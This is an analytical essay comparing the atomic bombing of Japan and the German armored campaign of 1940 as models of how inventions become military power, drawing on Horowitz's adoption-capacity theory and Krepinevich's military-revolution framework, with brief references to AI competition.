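# Nuclear weapons and blitzkrieg as models of how new technology becomes military power

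## Two accounts of how an invention becomes military power

Nuclear weapons and blitzkrieg are the two standard examples of a new technology changing the balance of military power, and people draw nearly opposite lessons from them. In August 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with a weapon that no other state had, which suggests that power goes to whoever has the invention. In the spring of 1940 the German army defeated France with tanks, aircraft and radios much like those of its opponents, by combining them in the fast mechanized attacks now known as blitzkrieg, or "lightning war". That victory suggests that power goes to whoever works out how to fight with the new technology.

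The same disagreement now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where three terms recur. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, improves for decades and comes to be used across the whole economy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) put AI in that class in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

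### From working device to usable force

A good idea goes through four steps before it produces a military result. The first, invention, ends when a device works. Production means making enough of them to matter. Fielding means supplying them to forces able to use them, which takes crews, bases, spare parts and training. The last step is doctrine, the shared ideas about how to fight that an armed force teaches, and organization, the units, commands and careers that let people act on those ideas.

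The steps can be decades apart. Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267. In his 1994 National Interest essay *Cavalry to Computer*, the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich points out that cannon did not appear on European battlefields in significant numbers until some sixty years later, and took almost another century to transform siege warfare. Gun makers first had to lengthen the barrels and find cheaper iron, powder makers had to improve the powder, and armies had to form siege trains to move and operate the guns.

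A force can also reach the third step and stall there. At Cambrai in November 1917, the British attacked with nearly five hundred tanks, supported by aircraft and wireless, and broke the German line on a twelve-kilometer front within hours. But their commanders had no plans to exploit such a fast breakthrough, and the tanks kept breaking down. *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study of earlier upheavals in warfare, sorts such failures by the stage at which they occurred. In some cases, the technology existed but the device proved impractical. In others, nobody could turn a device into a viable system, or a viable system had no operational concept, meaning a worked-out idea of how forces would use it in a campaign.

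The steps also don't always come in order. Armed forces can think and experiment before the equipment is ready, a point that CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, makes about carrier aviation. To outsiders, a force that does this will seem to have fielded the weapon suddenly.

### The rival claims

In the nuclear model, having the invention gives most of the military advantage, because fielding it is easy once it works. In the blitzkrieg model, rivals get similar technology, and the advantage goes to whoever organizes, trains and fights best with it. Both models are general claims, and the histories of the bomb and the German army fit them imperfectly.

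The two models differ first in how long a working device should take to produce a military effect. Under the nuclear model, the hard part comes before the device works, so the effect should follow a successful test within weeks or months, perhaps a year or two. Under the blitzkrieg model, the hard part starts once the device works, and years of exercises, arguments and failed designs should follow.

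The two models also differ in how rivals catch up. Under the nuclear model, everyone can see what the weapon does, so rivals start racing at once. They catch up as fast as they can reproduce the invention, because having it brings nearly the whole benefit. Under the blitzkrieg model, the hardware spreads early, often before any war, but the way of using it spreads slowly. Rivals may have all the hardware and still not understand what they lack until they lose a campaign.

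The two models also differ on the size of the first-mover advantage, which is what a state gains by having a capability before its rivals, for as long as the lead lasts. The nuclear model implies a large advantage that begins almost as soon as the device works and shrinks sharply when a rival's device works. In the extreme, it could be a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. The blitzkrieg model implies that the inventor may gain very little. Horowitz recounts that Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and valued it mainly for carrying planes that could spot targets for battleships. The benefit went to the American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship and saw that the carrier could be a mobile airfield with striking power of its own.

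The nuclear model would be weaker if a state owned a working super-weapon for years but could neither deliver it in quantity nor use it to get its way. A clumsy, badly organized force that won because it alone had the device would be evidence against the blitzkrieg model.

### Adoption capacity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) offered a way to predict which model an innovation will follow. To adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs money to buy or build the equipment and an organization able to change its recruiting, training and operations. He called this combination adoption capacity. He compared the money and organizational change an innovation requires with what a given state can supply.

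Horowitz measures financial intensity by the cost of each unit of hardware and by whether the underlying technology is commercial or exclusively military. Commercial technology spreads faster because companies sell it abroad and copy one another for profit. Stealth aircraft, which are expensive and have no civilian use, spread slowly.

Organizational capital is harder to observe. Horowitz judges how much of it an innovation requires by whether the innovation disrupts the force's critical task (what the organization sees as its purpose) or the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. He judges how much a military has by whether it already spends heavily on research and development, is young, and defines its critical task broadly. A navy that sees its job as controlling the sea can absorb aircraft more easily than one that sees its job as winning gun duels between battleships.

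Nuclear weapons, in his account, cost a great deal but require little organizational change. This combination matters so much because, in a line quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, "even rudimentary nuclear weapons are still instruments of enormous power." A state can build up a nuclear program gradually and still end with something that changes its position, whereas half a carrier force is worth little. Carriers require both heavy spending and major organizational change. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, and in 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at it. Blitzkrieg fits a third combination, in which the equipment is affordable but the organizational change is disruptive. Krepinevich's National Interest essay notes that in 1940 Britain and France had armored forces about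 equal to Germany's in size and quality, so lack of money did not hold them back. Where an innovation requires major changes in doctrine and organization, Horowitz expects smaller and more flexible actors to gain on the richest states.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High, falling over time | Low | Rich states pull ahead; some others shelter in alliances |
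| Carrier warfare | High | High | Few adopt; many buy submarines and anti-ship missiles instead |
| Blitzkrieg | Affordable for major powers | High | Flexible armies gain on rich ones |
| Suicide bombing by armed groups | Low | High | Young groups adopt; established ones mostly do not |

Which model fits therefore depends partly on how much the innovation forces an organization to change. The nuclear model holds where little change is needed. But the theory mainly concerns what happens after an innovation is introduced, including how other states copy it and what the first state gains by being first. It is much less relevant to how long the first state needed to turn a device into a force.

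Krepinevich and Horowitz also disagree about how expensive the bomb is. In the National Interest essay, Krepinevich calls the nuclear revolution "comparatively cheap", even counting its direct and initial costs. They differ partly because Krepinevich is considering how much destruction a state gets for its money, while Horowitz is considering how much it must spend to get the bomb at all. Horowitz's measure seems better for explaining who acquires the bomb, but it doesn't explain every case. As Horowitz himself stresses, some states could have afforded the bomb but preferred American protection.

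The organizational half of the theory has drawn the sharper criticism. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, tested it on terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to recruit and train in new ways. Using a group's age as his measure of rigidity, he found that young groups were more likely to adopt the tactic. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response*, objected that he had measured age from a group's founding to 2006, so a group formed in 1983 scored 23 and one formed in 2005 scored 1, even if each had lasted a single year. Of the 41 adopters in the data, 18 had formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and may have wanted to use the tactic from the start. Gilli and Gilli proposed size as a better measure of rigidity.

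Gilli and Gilli's other objection, that a group that did not adopt an innovation may never have wanted it, applies well beyond terrorism. When they added a measure of incentive, the mechanization of the enemy's army, the effect of a group's age was not statistically significant at the usual level in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that counting armored vehicles is an odd measure because suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, and Gilli and Gilli concede that it is imperfect. They also accept that organization constrains the adoption of other innovations, including drones. The exchange weakens one statistical test but does not overturn the historical cases. In those cases too, however, a rival's failure to copy an innovation shows incapacity only if the rival was trying to copy it.

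### Marshall, Krepinevich and the military revolution

An older line of thought came from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition and was directed for decades by Andrew Marshall. In the 1970s his staff noticed that Soviet officers were writing about a coming "military-technical revolution", set off largely by American sensors and precision weapons. The Americans themselves had not theorized much about these technologies. Marshall asked Krepinevich, then his military assistant, to find out whether the Soviet writers were right. Krepinevich circulated his assessment inside the government and published it ten years later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002).

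His answer was that such a revolution happens when four things combine: new technology, new military systems built from it, new operational concepts, and changed organizations. Military effectiveness then rises dramatically, often tenfold or more. In the German case, the technology was better engines, aircraft and radio; the systems were tanks and warplanes; the concept was rapid mechanized maneuver; and the organization was the panzer division, which freed tanks from the pace of soldiers on foot. In the 1994 essay, Krepinevich called each element necessary but not sufficient on its own. In Marshall's own formula, which CSET quotes, "Technology makes possible the revolution," but the revolution itself happens only once there are new concepts and, in many cases, new organizations.

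In a memo of May 1994, which Air & Space Forces Magazine excerpted in *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall wrote that the countries that did well in the first years of the Second World War were those that had developed concepts, reorganized, trained and written doctrine beforehand. He wanted the United States to lead in that work even more than in technology. Marshall thought his country had time, with no large threat in sight. A state that fears a rival is months from a decisive weapon might reasonably set different priorities.

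Not everyone accepts that these changes are revolutions. In *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* (2025), which reproduces an earlier Marshall memo, the military historian Christopher Lawrence remarks that he has always believed in an evolution in military affairs. Krepinevich had already argued that a change can build up slowly and still be revolutionary if it is large and people recognize fairly suddenly that the old measures of strength no longer work.

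A more serious difficulty is that the four-part account is partly true by definition. If "military revolution" means all four elements together, technology alone can never produce one, whatever the historical evidence. The account therefore cannot refute the nuclear model. Investigators can still use it to decide where to look, and Krepinevich's reading of the past is more varied than his definition. In the American Civil War, both sides were slow to see how rifled weapons had affected their tactics, and neither gained much. In 1940, only Germany exploited mechanized warfare. The United States and Japan both mastered the carrier, so neither dominated the other as Germany dominated its neighbors on land. With nuclear weapons, and perhaps with the British battleship Dreadnought, the advantage was so obvious that everyone able to compete quickly began to do so. The nuclear and blitzkrieg models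 thus correspond to two of at least four historical patterns.

Krepinevich put the emergence of nuclear weapons and their doctrine at ten to fifteen years, and the shift from the trenches of the First World War to mechanized warfare at about a generation. The gap is much smaller than the popular contrast between the bomb and the tank suggests. This is because he counts the time until missiles, doctrine and organizations are in place, while in the nuclear model the process ends when a state has its first bomb it can drop.

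### Five questions for the cases

1. How long did it take to get from a working device to a military effect? First use and a dependable force are different effects, and a case can be fast by one measure and slow by the other.

2. What already existed? By the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph, and commerce had paid for much of the track. The Prussian army could move quickly once it saw how to combine them. A short interval may mean that the invention was easy to use, or that somebody had spent decades preparing the ground.

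3. What did the armed forces have to reorganize, and whose standing suffered? New equipment that helps a powerful branch do its usual job meets little resistance. Equipment that threatens to make battleship admirals unimportant meets a good deal.

4. How soon did rivals match it? Britain launched Dreadnought in 1906, and by 1910 German shipbuilding had partly offset the lead. Rivals can also answer a weapon without copying it, as navies do when they buy submarines to threaten carriers, or decide that they do not want it.

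5. What political result did it bring? Germany's methods conquered France in six weeks, yet within a few years the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had caught up with them. Some observers have concluded that large nuclear stockpiles are useful only for deterring war. A weapon can transform the fighting, or the fear of it, and still not get its owner what the owner wanted.

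## The Manhattan Project: from first test to use in three weeks

Before dawn on July 16, 1945, American scientists exploded the first atomic device on top of a steel tower in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. Twenty-one days later a single bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima, and on August 9 another destroyed a large part of Nagasaki. Japan surrendered on August 14. According to Craven and Cate's official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II* (1953), the airplane had taken a generation to revolutionize war, and the atomic bomb threatened to do it overnight. The Manhattan Project is the strongest support for the nuclear model, and people cite it when they call for a crash program in AI.

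### Where the money went

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project, the US Army's program to build the bomb, had cost about $1.9 billion, a little under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from a once-secret personnel report. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, less than two years after the bomb had been little more than an idea on paper. Turnover was high, and about a fifth of the workers building the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, left each month. Wellerstein estimates that the project therefore had to hire nearly half a million people by August 1945, or about one American in 250. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, accounted for a couple of thousand at most.

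In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein calculates that about 80 percent of the project's spending went on plants to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in an explosive chain reaction. Los Alamos received 4 percent.

Fissile material cost so much because natural uranium contains very little of it. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can. The two are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight, and each pass enriches the uranium only a little. The project pursued three enrichment methods in parallel at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* The largest plant, K-25, pumped uranium gas through porous barriers and cost $512 million,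 about seven times as much as Los Alamos. Hanford instead made plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Its reactors turned some of the uranium-238 in their fuel into plutonium, and chemical plants then extracted it.

Nearly three-quarters of the spending went on building and equipping the sites rather than running them. The United States was paying for a system that could keep producing bombs after the first three or four. The physicist Niels Bohr reportedly told a colleague at Los Alamos that he had always said building a bomb would mean turning the whole country into a factory.

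This makes "invention" an awkward word for what happened. Production normally follows a working device, but here most of the production system had to exist before anyone could test whether the device worked. Having the bomb in 1945 depended mainly on having the factories, since the basic physics was no secret. Wellerstein argues that Germany's scientists were not very far behind in understanding, and that Germany came nowhere near a bomb because it never started an industrial program. The Soviet Union later had help from spies, but by estimates he cites it still needed about 600,000 people.

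### The design that Trinity tested

The design work was harder than Los Alamos's small share of the budget suggests. The simplest bomb is a gun that fires one piece of fissile material into another to form a critical mass, the amount needed for a chain reaction to sustain itself. Engineers understood guns, and at first they expected to use this design for both uranium and plutonium. In the spring and summer of 1944, tests showed that plutonium from Hanford would contain too much plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons. These neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force.

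The project's leaders gave up on the plutonium gun on July 17, 1944, according to *Manhattan*, the Army's official history of the project (Jones, 1985). That left implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from every side at once, with almost perfect symmetry, until it becomes critical. By December the early tests had gone so badly that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and his scientific adviser James Conant decided to save all the uranium for the gun-type bomb. If implosion had failed, the $390 million spent making plutonium at Hanford would not have produced a weapon.

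Trinity tested the implosion design. The Hiroshima bomb was a uranium gun, and nobody had ever exploded one. Its designers were confident enough to rely on test firings that used harmless uranium-238 instead of uranium-235. The bomb's date therefore depended mainly on how fast Oak Ridge could supply uranium-235. In August 1944 Groves had told the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that if he had to rely on the gun alone, the first bomb would be ready by August 1, 1945, with one or two more by the end of the year. He was right about the first date to within about a day. The cruiser Indianapolis left San Francisco with part of the Hiroshima bomb's fissile material a few hours after Trinity.

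Nagasaki is a better measure than Hiroshima of the time from test to use, because the bomb dropped there used the design tested at Trinity, while the Hiroshima bomb used a different one. The interval was then 24 days instead of three weeks, which does little to weaken the nuclear model. It seems to have been short because the supply of material was the last obstacle, and the people who were to deliver the bomb had prepared while they waited.

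### Preparing to deliver a bomb that did not yet exist

Fielding the bomb cost very little compared with making it. Under the name Silverplate, the Army Air Forces adapted B-29 bombers, trained their crews and supported them overseas. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of this work at $76 million in 1996 dollars, about 0.4 percent of the $20 billion spent on the project itself. The $76 million covers changes to 46 bombers but apparently not the price of the bombers.

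The calendar gives a different impression. These dates come from Jones and from Craven and Cate.

| Date | The bomb | The force to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| September 1943 | Los Alamos begins testing guns | The B-29 becomes the preferred carrier |
| March 1944 | Los Alamos orders uranium guns | Groves and General Henry Arnold, the air chief, divide the work |
| July–October 1944 | Project leaders drop the plutonium gun | Crews gather in Utah; the first modified B-29s arrive |
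| December 1944 | Implosion tests disappoint | The 509th Composite Group comes into being |
| February 1945 | Los Alamos settles both designs | Groves picks the island of Tinian; Navy builders start work |
| May–July 1945 | Scientists prepare and carry out Trinity | The group moves to Tinian and trains there |
| Late July 1945 | Bomb parts reach Tinian | Crews rehearse over Japan |

Preparations for delivery began about 22 months before Trinity. The designers made the bomb fit the B-29, so the plane needed only modest changes, but the first modified aircraft flew poorly and their new equipment had weak points. Lower levels of the air staff were reluctant to give up more B-29s, which were scarce. Groves appealed to Arnold, who promised as many as the group needed, and fifteen better planes arrived in the spring of 1945.

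The 509th had an authorized strength of 225 officers and 1,542 enlisted men. Its commander, Colonel Paul Tibbets, had flown heavy bombers in Europe and tested the B-29, and he could choose almost anyone he wanted. He built the group around the 393rd Bombardment Squadron, which was already well into ordinary training in Nebraska. The 393rd was the only tactical unit that existed beforehand, according to Whiteman Air Force Base's *Team Whiteman remembers 74th anniversary of atomic bombing*. The Air Forces created the group's other units for the mission, including maintenance, transport and military police, so that the group could support itself and keep its mission secret. At first only Tibbets knew what the crews would drop. They practiced releasing dummy bombs from high altitude in Utah and made long flights over water from Cuba.

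Los Alamos sent its own team, led by the naval officer William Parsons, to handle the weapons. The team, called Project Alberta, tested the components on Tinian, assembled each bomb and inspected it in the bomb bay. Parsons flew on the Hiroshima mission and finished arming the bomb in the air, to reduce the danger of an accidental explosion on takeoff.

The base on Tinian was 125 miles closer to Japan than Guam, which mattered for a heavily loaded plane, and its port was less crowded. Even so, ships carrying the group's supplies waited to unload until Groves got the head of the Navy to intervene. On July 1 an inspector visited Iwo Jima, where a bomber in trouble was supposed to transfer its bomb to another plane, and found that work on the site had barely begun.

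Each of these problems disappeared once someone senior heard about it. This differs greatly from the organizational struggles in the blitzkrieg model. The group's chain of command was so irregular that officers on Tinian did not understand it, and other airmen mocked a unit that seemed excused from the ordinary war. But nobody's career or branch was at stake. The crews did what bomber crews already did, which fits Horowitz's view that nuclear weapons demand little organizational change. Craven and Cate remark that the crews delivered the bomb much as others had delivered hundreds of thousands of bombs before it.

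### What the war had already supplied

Fewer than two thousand people could field the bomb because a far larger force had already solved most of their problems. The B-29 cost $3 billion to design and produce, according to Flight Journal, more than one and a half times as much as the Manhattan Project. The Army had asked manufacturers for a very long-range bomber nearly two years before Pearl Harbor, according to NDTV's *Why the B-29 Superfortress Was WWII's Costliest and Most Advanced Bomber*, and the plane entered service only in 1944. It was designed to carry conventional bombs. If the Manhattan Project had also had to pay for its own bomber and wait for it, the ratio of fielding to invention would have been much higher than 0.4 percent.

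The United States also already had a base on Tinian, one of the Mariana Islands its forces had taken from Japan in 1944. More than 500 aircraft regularly used Tinian's runways, according to the National Park Service's *Tinian Island during the Manhattan Project*, and some of them were firebombing Japanese cities and mining Japanese harbors. The 509th joined them on the island and used the same weather reports, rescue services and target intelligence.

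By August 1945 Japan could barely defend itself against air attack. Over the whole campaign the Americans lost B-29s on only 1.38 percent of combat sorties. They achieved that rate through hard fighting, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes losses as heavy in February 1945. Six months later the Enola Gay, the plane that bombed Hiroshima, could fly in with two observation aircraft and no guns except those in its tail. Its crew saw no hostile planes and only about twenty badly aimed bursts of anti-aircraft fire. People below had grown used to small formations, and many ignored them. The Americans had enough material for only two bombs, so sending one across well-defended territory in a nearly unarmed plane would have been a much bigger gamble.

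Japan also could not retaliate in kind, because it had no atomic bomb and its bombers could not reach American cities. The United States could therefore do without capabilities that later nuclear powers needed, such as warning systems and forces able to survive an attack.

Even with these advantages, the second mission nearly failed. A faulty pump trapped 600 gallons of fuel on the B-29 carrying the bomb, and General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy, let it take off anyway because the weather was getting worse. One of the observation planes missed the rendezvous. The crew made three runs over Kokura, their primary target, but couldn't see it through the haze and smoke. They reached Nagasaki with enough fuel for a single run and decided, against orders, to drop by radar if they had to. At the last moment the bombardier found a gap in the clouds and dropped the bomb. They landed on Okinawa with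 a few gallons of fuel left.

In defense of the nuclear model, the mission succeeded anyway, with a small unit and little practice under fire. A weapon this destructive can succeed despite mistakes that would ruin an armored offensive. A country without B-29s might also have found a cruder way to deliver it. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a 1939 letter that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft, and Craven and Cate think he had in mind ships or hidden mines. But a ship would have had to enter an enemy harbor in wartime, and could have reached only a port. Fielding the bomb was easy for a country that already had the world's largest bomber force within range of an enemy whose air defenses had collapsed.

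### Did the bomb make Japan surrender?

The nuclear model rests on the assumption that the bomb, once delivered, was decisive. President Truman wrote in a January 1953 letter, reproduced by Craven and Cate, that dropping the bombs had ended the war and that the Russians had made no military contribution to victory over Japan. But the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which the government had sent to study the evidence, judged in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, without the bomb, without Soviet entry into the war and without an invasion, because blockade, military defeat and ordinary bombing would have been enough. Nobody can test that judgment, but it was based on Japanese records and interviews with Japanese leaders.

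The other main explanation for Japan's surrender is the Soviet attack, and the timing makes it a serious one. Japan's leaders knew by August 7 what had hit Hiroshima. The prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, and his foreign minister urged the emperor to accept the Allied terms, but the military leaders still refused. Around four in the morning on August 9, Tokyo learned that the Soviet Union had declared war. Within hours, before the second bomb fell, Suzuki and the emperor decided on immediate peace. The Soviet declaration also ended Japan's months-long effort to get Moscow to help arrange a settlement. But Suzuki had already lost most of his hope in Moscow by mid-July, which weakens the idea that losing this diplomatic option was decisive.

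Neither shock persuaded the military leaders. The inner council met later that morning and split evenly, and news of Nagasaki did not break the deadlock. The emperor had to settle the matter himself that night, so the dispute is about both what moved him and what allowed the generals to obey. In his broadcast to the nation, he spoke of a "most cruel bomb". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Bombers Defeated Japan*, the chief cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, told American interviewers that the bomb offered a chance to end the war without blaming the military or anyone else. His remark is evidence that the bomb mattered, but it also shows why Japanese leaders might have exaggerated its importance afterwards, since losing to a new weapon of incalculable power was less shameful than losing to blockade and bad strategy.

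Jones follows the historian Robert Butow, who argued in 1954 that the two bombs and the Soviet attack together created the unusual conditions in which the emperor could intervene. This seems the safest reading, because the events came too close together to separate their effects. The events may also have been connected. Craven and Cate have no direct evidence, but think it reasonable to suppose that Hiroshima led Stalin to attack sooner than he had planned.

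If several causes led Japan to surrender, the bomb is a weaker example of decisive advantage than its reputation suggests. It completed the defeat of a country that had already lost its navy, its air cover and most of its imports. American bombers destroyed roughly 178 square miles of Japanese cities, about 6 of them with the two atomic bombs. By the first American estimates, the fire raid on Tokyo in March killed slightly more people than the attack on Hiroshima. The atomic bomb let a single plane do such damage, and it created the fear that more planes would follow. But the United States had no more bombs ready after the first two, and Groves was holding back the material for a third.

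## Tanks in 1940: better organization against more machines

The British army first sent tanks into battle in September 1916. Almost twenty-four years passed before any army used them to force a great power out of a war, whereas the atomic bombing of Hiroshima came three weeks after the Trinity test. The German army was the first to use tanks to do this, even though Germany had built only about twenty in the First World War and the Treaty of Versailles then forbade it to own any.

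### Inventors who did not profit

British officers had ideas for using tanks long before 1940. In May 1918 Colonel J. F. C. Fuller of the Tank Corps drew up a plan for the next year's offensive, in which fast tanks would drive through gaps in the front and overrun German headquarters before the staffs could move. The plan depended on a tank that could do twenty miles an hour, which might not have been ready even if the war had gone on.

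In 1927 and 1928 the British army tested an Experimental Mechanized Force, which combined light and medium tanks with machine gunners, artillery and engineers, all on wheels or tracks. This mix of arms was similar to what Germany later sent into France, but the vehicles were so mismatched that they could keep together only at very low speed. Some tank officers mistakenly concluded that the other arms were holding them back and that tanks should fight more or less alone. The War Office broke up the force in 1928, partly to save money and partly because conservative officers opposed it. A second trial in 1934 went so badly that it ended the influence of General George Lindsay, one of the few senior men who wanted tanks, infantry and guns in a single division.

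Resistance from cavalrymen explains only part of this. The British army regularly swapped units between Britain and garrisons in the Middle East and India, where it needed infantry to put down disorder. Before mechanizing a battalion at home, it had to consider how that battalion would serve in India. Like the other victors, Britain also had stockpiles of 1918 equipment to use up first. The newly independent Royal Air Force did not want close ties to the army. When some of its pilots practiced supporting tanks during exercises in 1926, the Air Ministry asked the army to stop encouraging them.

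Germany had no stockpiles. The Treaty of Versailles left it with 100,000 long-service professionals, who worked out how they wanted to fight before they had the equipment. Their 1921 regulations already covered tanks and close air support, though the treaty banned both. They tested equipment secretly in the Soviet Union and used mock-ups at home. Heinz Guderian, who had worked with radio in 1914, had decided by 1929 that tanks were of little use unless infantry, artillery, engineers and supplies could move at the same pace. In 1931 he took command of a motor transport battalion and rehearsed with dummy tanks. In 1935 Hitler formed the first three panzer divisions.

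The Soviet case is odder because the country had the money, the machines and the doctrine, then crippled the doctrine for reasons of internal politics. By 1936 Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and his circle had established an official doctrine of deep attacks by massed tanks, artillery and aircraft, and Soviet factories had built 5,000 armored vehicles. Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot in 1937 and, over the next four years, imprisoned or killed at least a fifth of the officer corps. In July 1939 a commission ordered the army to break up some of its large tank formations. A month later, on the Mongolian border, where the purge had hardly reached, Tukhachevsky's pupil Georgi Zhukov encircled a Japanese division with nearly 500 light tanks. Horowitz's concept of adoption capacity, which combines money with organizational flexibility, doesn't obviously account for this political interference.

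### The machines in May 1940

In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German army officer with full access to the military archives, counted 4,204 Allied tanks and 2,439 German ones, leaving out German command vehicles. The Allied total included 3,254 French tanks on the northeastern front, 640 British tanks, about half of them still on their way across the Channel, and about 310 Belgian and Dutch armored vehicles. The American historian Robert Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (1974), gave a much lower French figure, roughly level with the German one. Historians differ over which vehicles to call tanks and which were ready for combat. Germany had no meaningful lead in numbers on either count.

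Most German tanks were no better than Allied ones. The most common were the Panzer I, which had two machine guns and no cannon, and the Panzer II, whose 20-millimeter gun could do little against heavy armor. The French B-1 bis had 60 millimeters of frontal armor, a 47-millimeter gun in the turret and a 75-millimeter gun in the hull. It gave the Germans a good deal of trouble, but France never built more than fifty a month.

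German tanks were better designed for crews to work together. In the French B-1 bis, one man in the turret both commanded the tank and fired the gun. The turrets of the newer Panzer III and IV held three men, so the commander could look around and think. Guderian also insisted on a radio in every armored vehicle. The French often gave radios only to command tanks, whose officers directed the others with flags and hand signals. French regulations discouraged radio because the enemy might be listening.

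The blitzkrieg model starts from the premise that both sides had "similar technology", which needs qualifying. The French tanks had better armor and guns, while the newer German ones had better radios and turrets. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* credits the German radio advantage to Guderian's orders. France could make radios too, but its army did not expect to fight the kind of battle in which every tank needed one.

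### Divisions, orders and aircraft

By May 1940 Germany had put its tanks into ten armored divisions and massed most of those in a few large groups. France had three armored and three mechanized divisions, plus 27 separate tank battalions, and according to Doughty it scattered them among eight armies.

A panzer division combined tanks with its own motorized infantry, artillery, engineers, reconnaissance troops and antitank guns, and its headquarters practiced mixing them as the situation required. German tank crews trained to avoid fights with enemy tanks. If they met some, they might fall back and draw them onto a hidden line of antitank guns. The French armored divisions, which the army formed only after the war had begun, were short of nearly everything except tanks. Their manual for large armored units came out in March 1940, a few weeks before the invasion.

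French officers had reasons for their approach. The First World War had killed over 4 percent of the population, and the army responded with what Small Wars Journal describes as a doctrine of firepower, strong defense and "methodical battle". Commanders planned each attack in detail, artillery prepared the way, and infantry and tanks advanced a set distance, then stopped until the guns caught up. The method was deliberately slow, and it spared lives in the conditions of 1918. *The Big Three Revisited* quotes French instructions from 1936 that compared the antitank gun's effect on tanks to the machine gun's effect on infantry. Three years later, a retired French general pointed out that a shell costing 150 francs could destroy a tank costing a million.

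Politics mattered as well. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, published a book calling for an armored force of 100,000 professionals. French republicans associated professional armies with coups and foreign adventures, and preferred to rely on a mass of citizen-soldiers. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, considered de Gaulle's proposal a threat to peace. Doughty argues that by tying tanks to professional soldiers, de Gaulle made armor part of a dispute about the republic, and that France rejected the armored corps without properly considering what it could do. Conscripts served only a year between 1928 and 1935, which also made it attractive to fight in a simple, tightly controlled way.

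The two armies differed most in how fast they made decisions. According to HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, a 2006 review of Frieser's book, German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days. Germany had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators. German commanders also went forward to see for themselves and expected subordinates to decide how to carry out an order. American officers usually call this *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. Newland, in *The Germans and the Exercise of Military Power* (2006), notes that the German army seldom used the word but agrees that its commanders had great freedom.

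German close air support was less developed than its reputation suggests. Germany had dive-bombers, and small liaison teams with the leading corps and armored divisions could radio requests to the air force. But the teams could not direct pilots to a target by radio, and they served only the main effort. Other units had to request support in advance and might get none.

### From Sedan to the Channel

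The German plan sent most of the armor through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Belgium and Luxembourg, to cross the Meuse River near Sedan. Meanwhile, an attack farther north drew the best French and British mobile forces into Belgium. In a later essay in *Challenging the United States Symmetrically and Asymmetrically* (Matthews, 1998), Doughty followed Guderian's corps through the first week, and his account differs greatly from the rapid advance shown in newsreels.

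On May 10 a single company of Belgian light infantry, from a battalion that traveled mainly by bicycle, held up the 1st Panzer Division at the village of Bodange and endangered the whole German timetable. On May 13 Guderian's three divisions tried to cross the Meuse against hardly more than two French regiments. Of the six main crossings, one succeeded at once and another got sizeable forces over after several attempts. Both were in the 1st Panzer Division's sector. The 2nd Panzer Division's infantry got across only after the 1st had cleared the far bank. The 10th managed to land two squads, one led by an engineer staff sergeant, and they established a small bridgehead. The Germans finished one bridge overnight, but their first tank regiment was not fully across until eight the next morning. Until then, an antitank company and some engineers led the attack.

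German aircraft helped most by frightening French soldiers. A long series of smaller attacks on May 13 wore down the infantry's will to fight and contributed to the collapse of the division holding the river. But the German air force did not stop the French from moving nine divisions toward the breach, and the French Second Army reported only two tanks destroyed from the air. German planes also killed two German commanders by mistake.

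Those nine divisions are the best reason to think that speed of decision mattered. France had the troops and sent them, but its high command was slow to see the danger and committed its armor piecemeal. Marc Bloch, a historian who served as a French officer in 1940, wrote that "the metronome at headquarters was always set at too slow a beat" (quoted by the defense writer Michael Peck).

On May 15, at Chagny, 20 kilometers southwest of Sedan, a French rifle company with some horse cavalry and several antitank guns turned back most of the 1st Panzer Division's tanks, because the Germans had let their tanks and infantry separate. The tanks got through only after Colonel Hermann Balck's infantry had fought past the next village and threatened the defenders from behind. Because the same division first failed and then succeeded with the same machines, this action is better evidence for combining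 arms than victories by complete panzer divisions.

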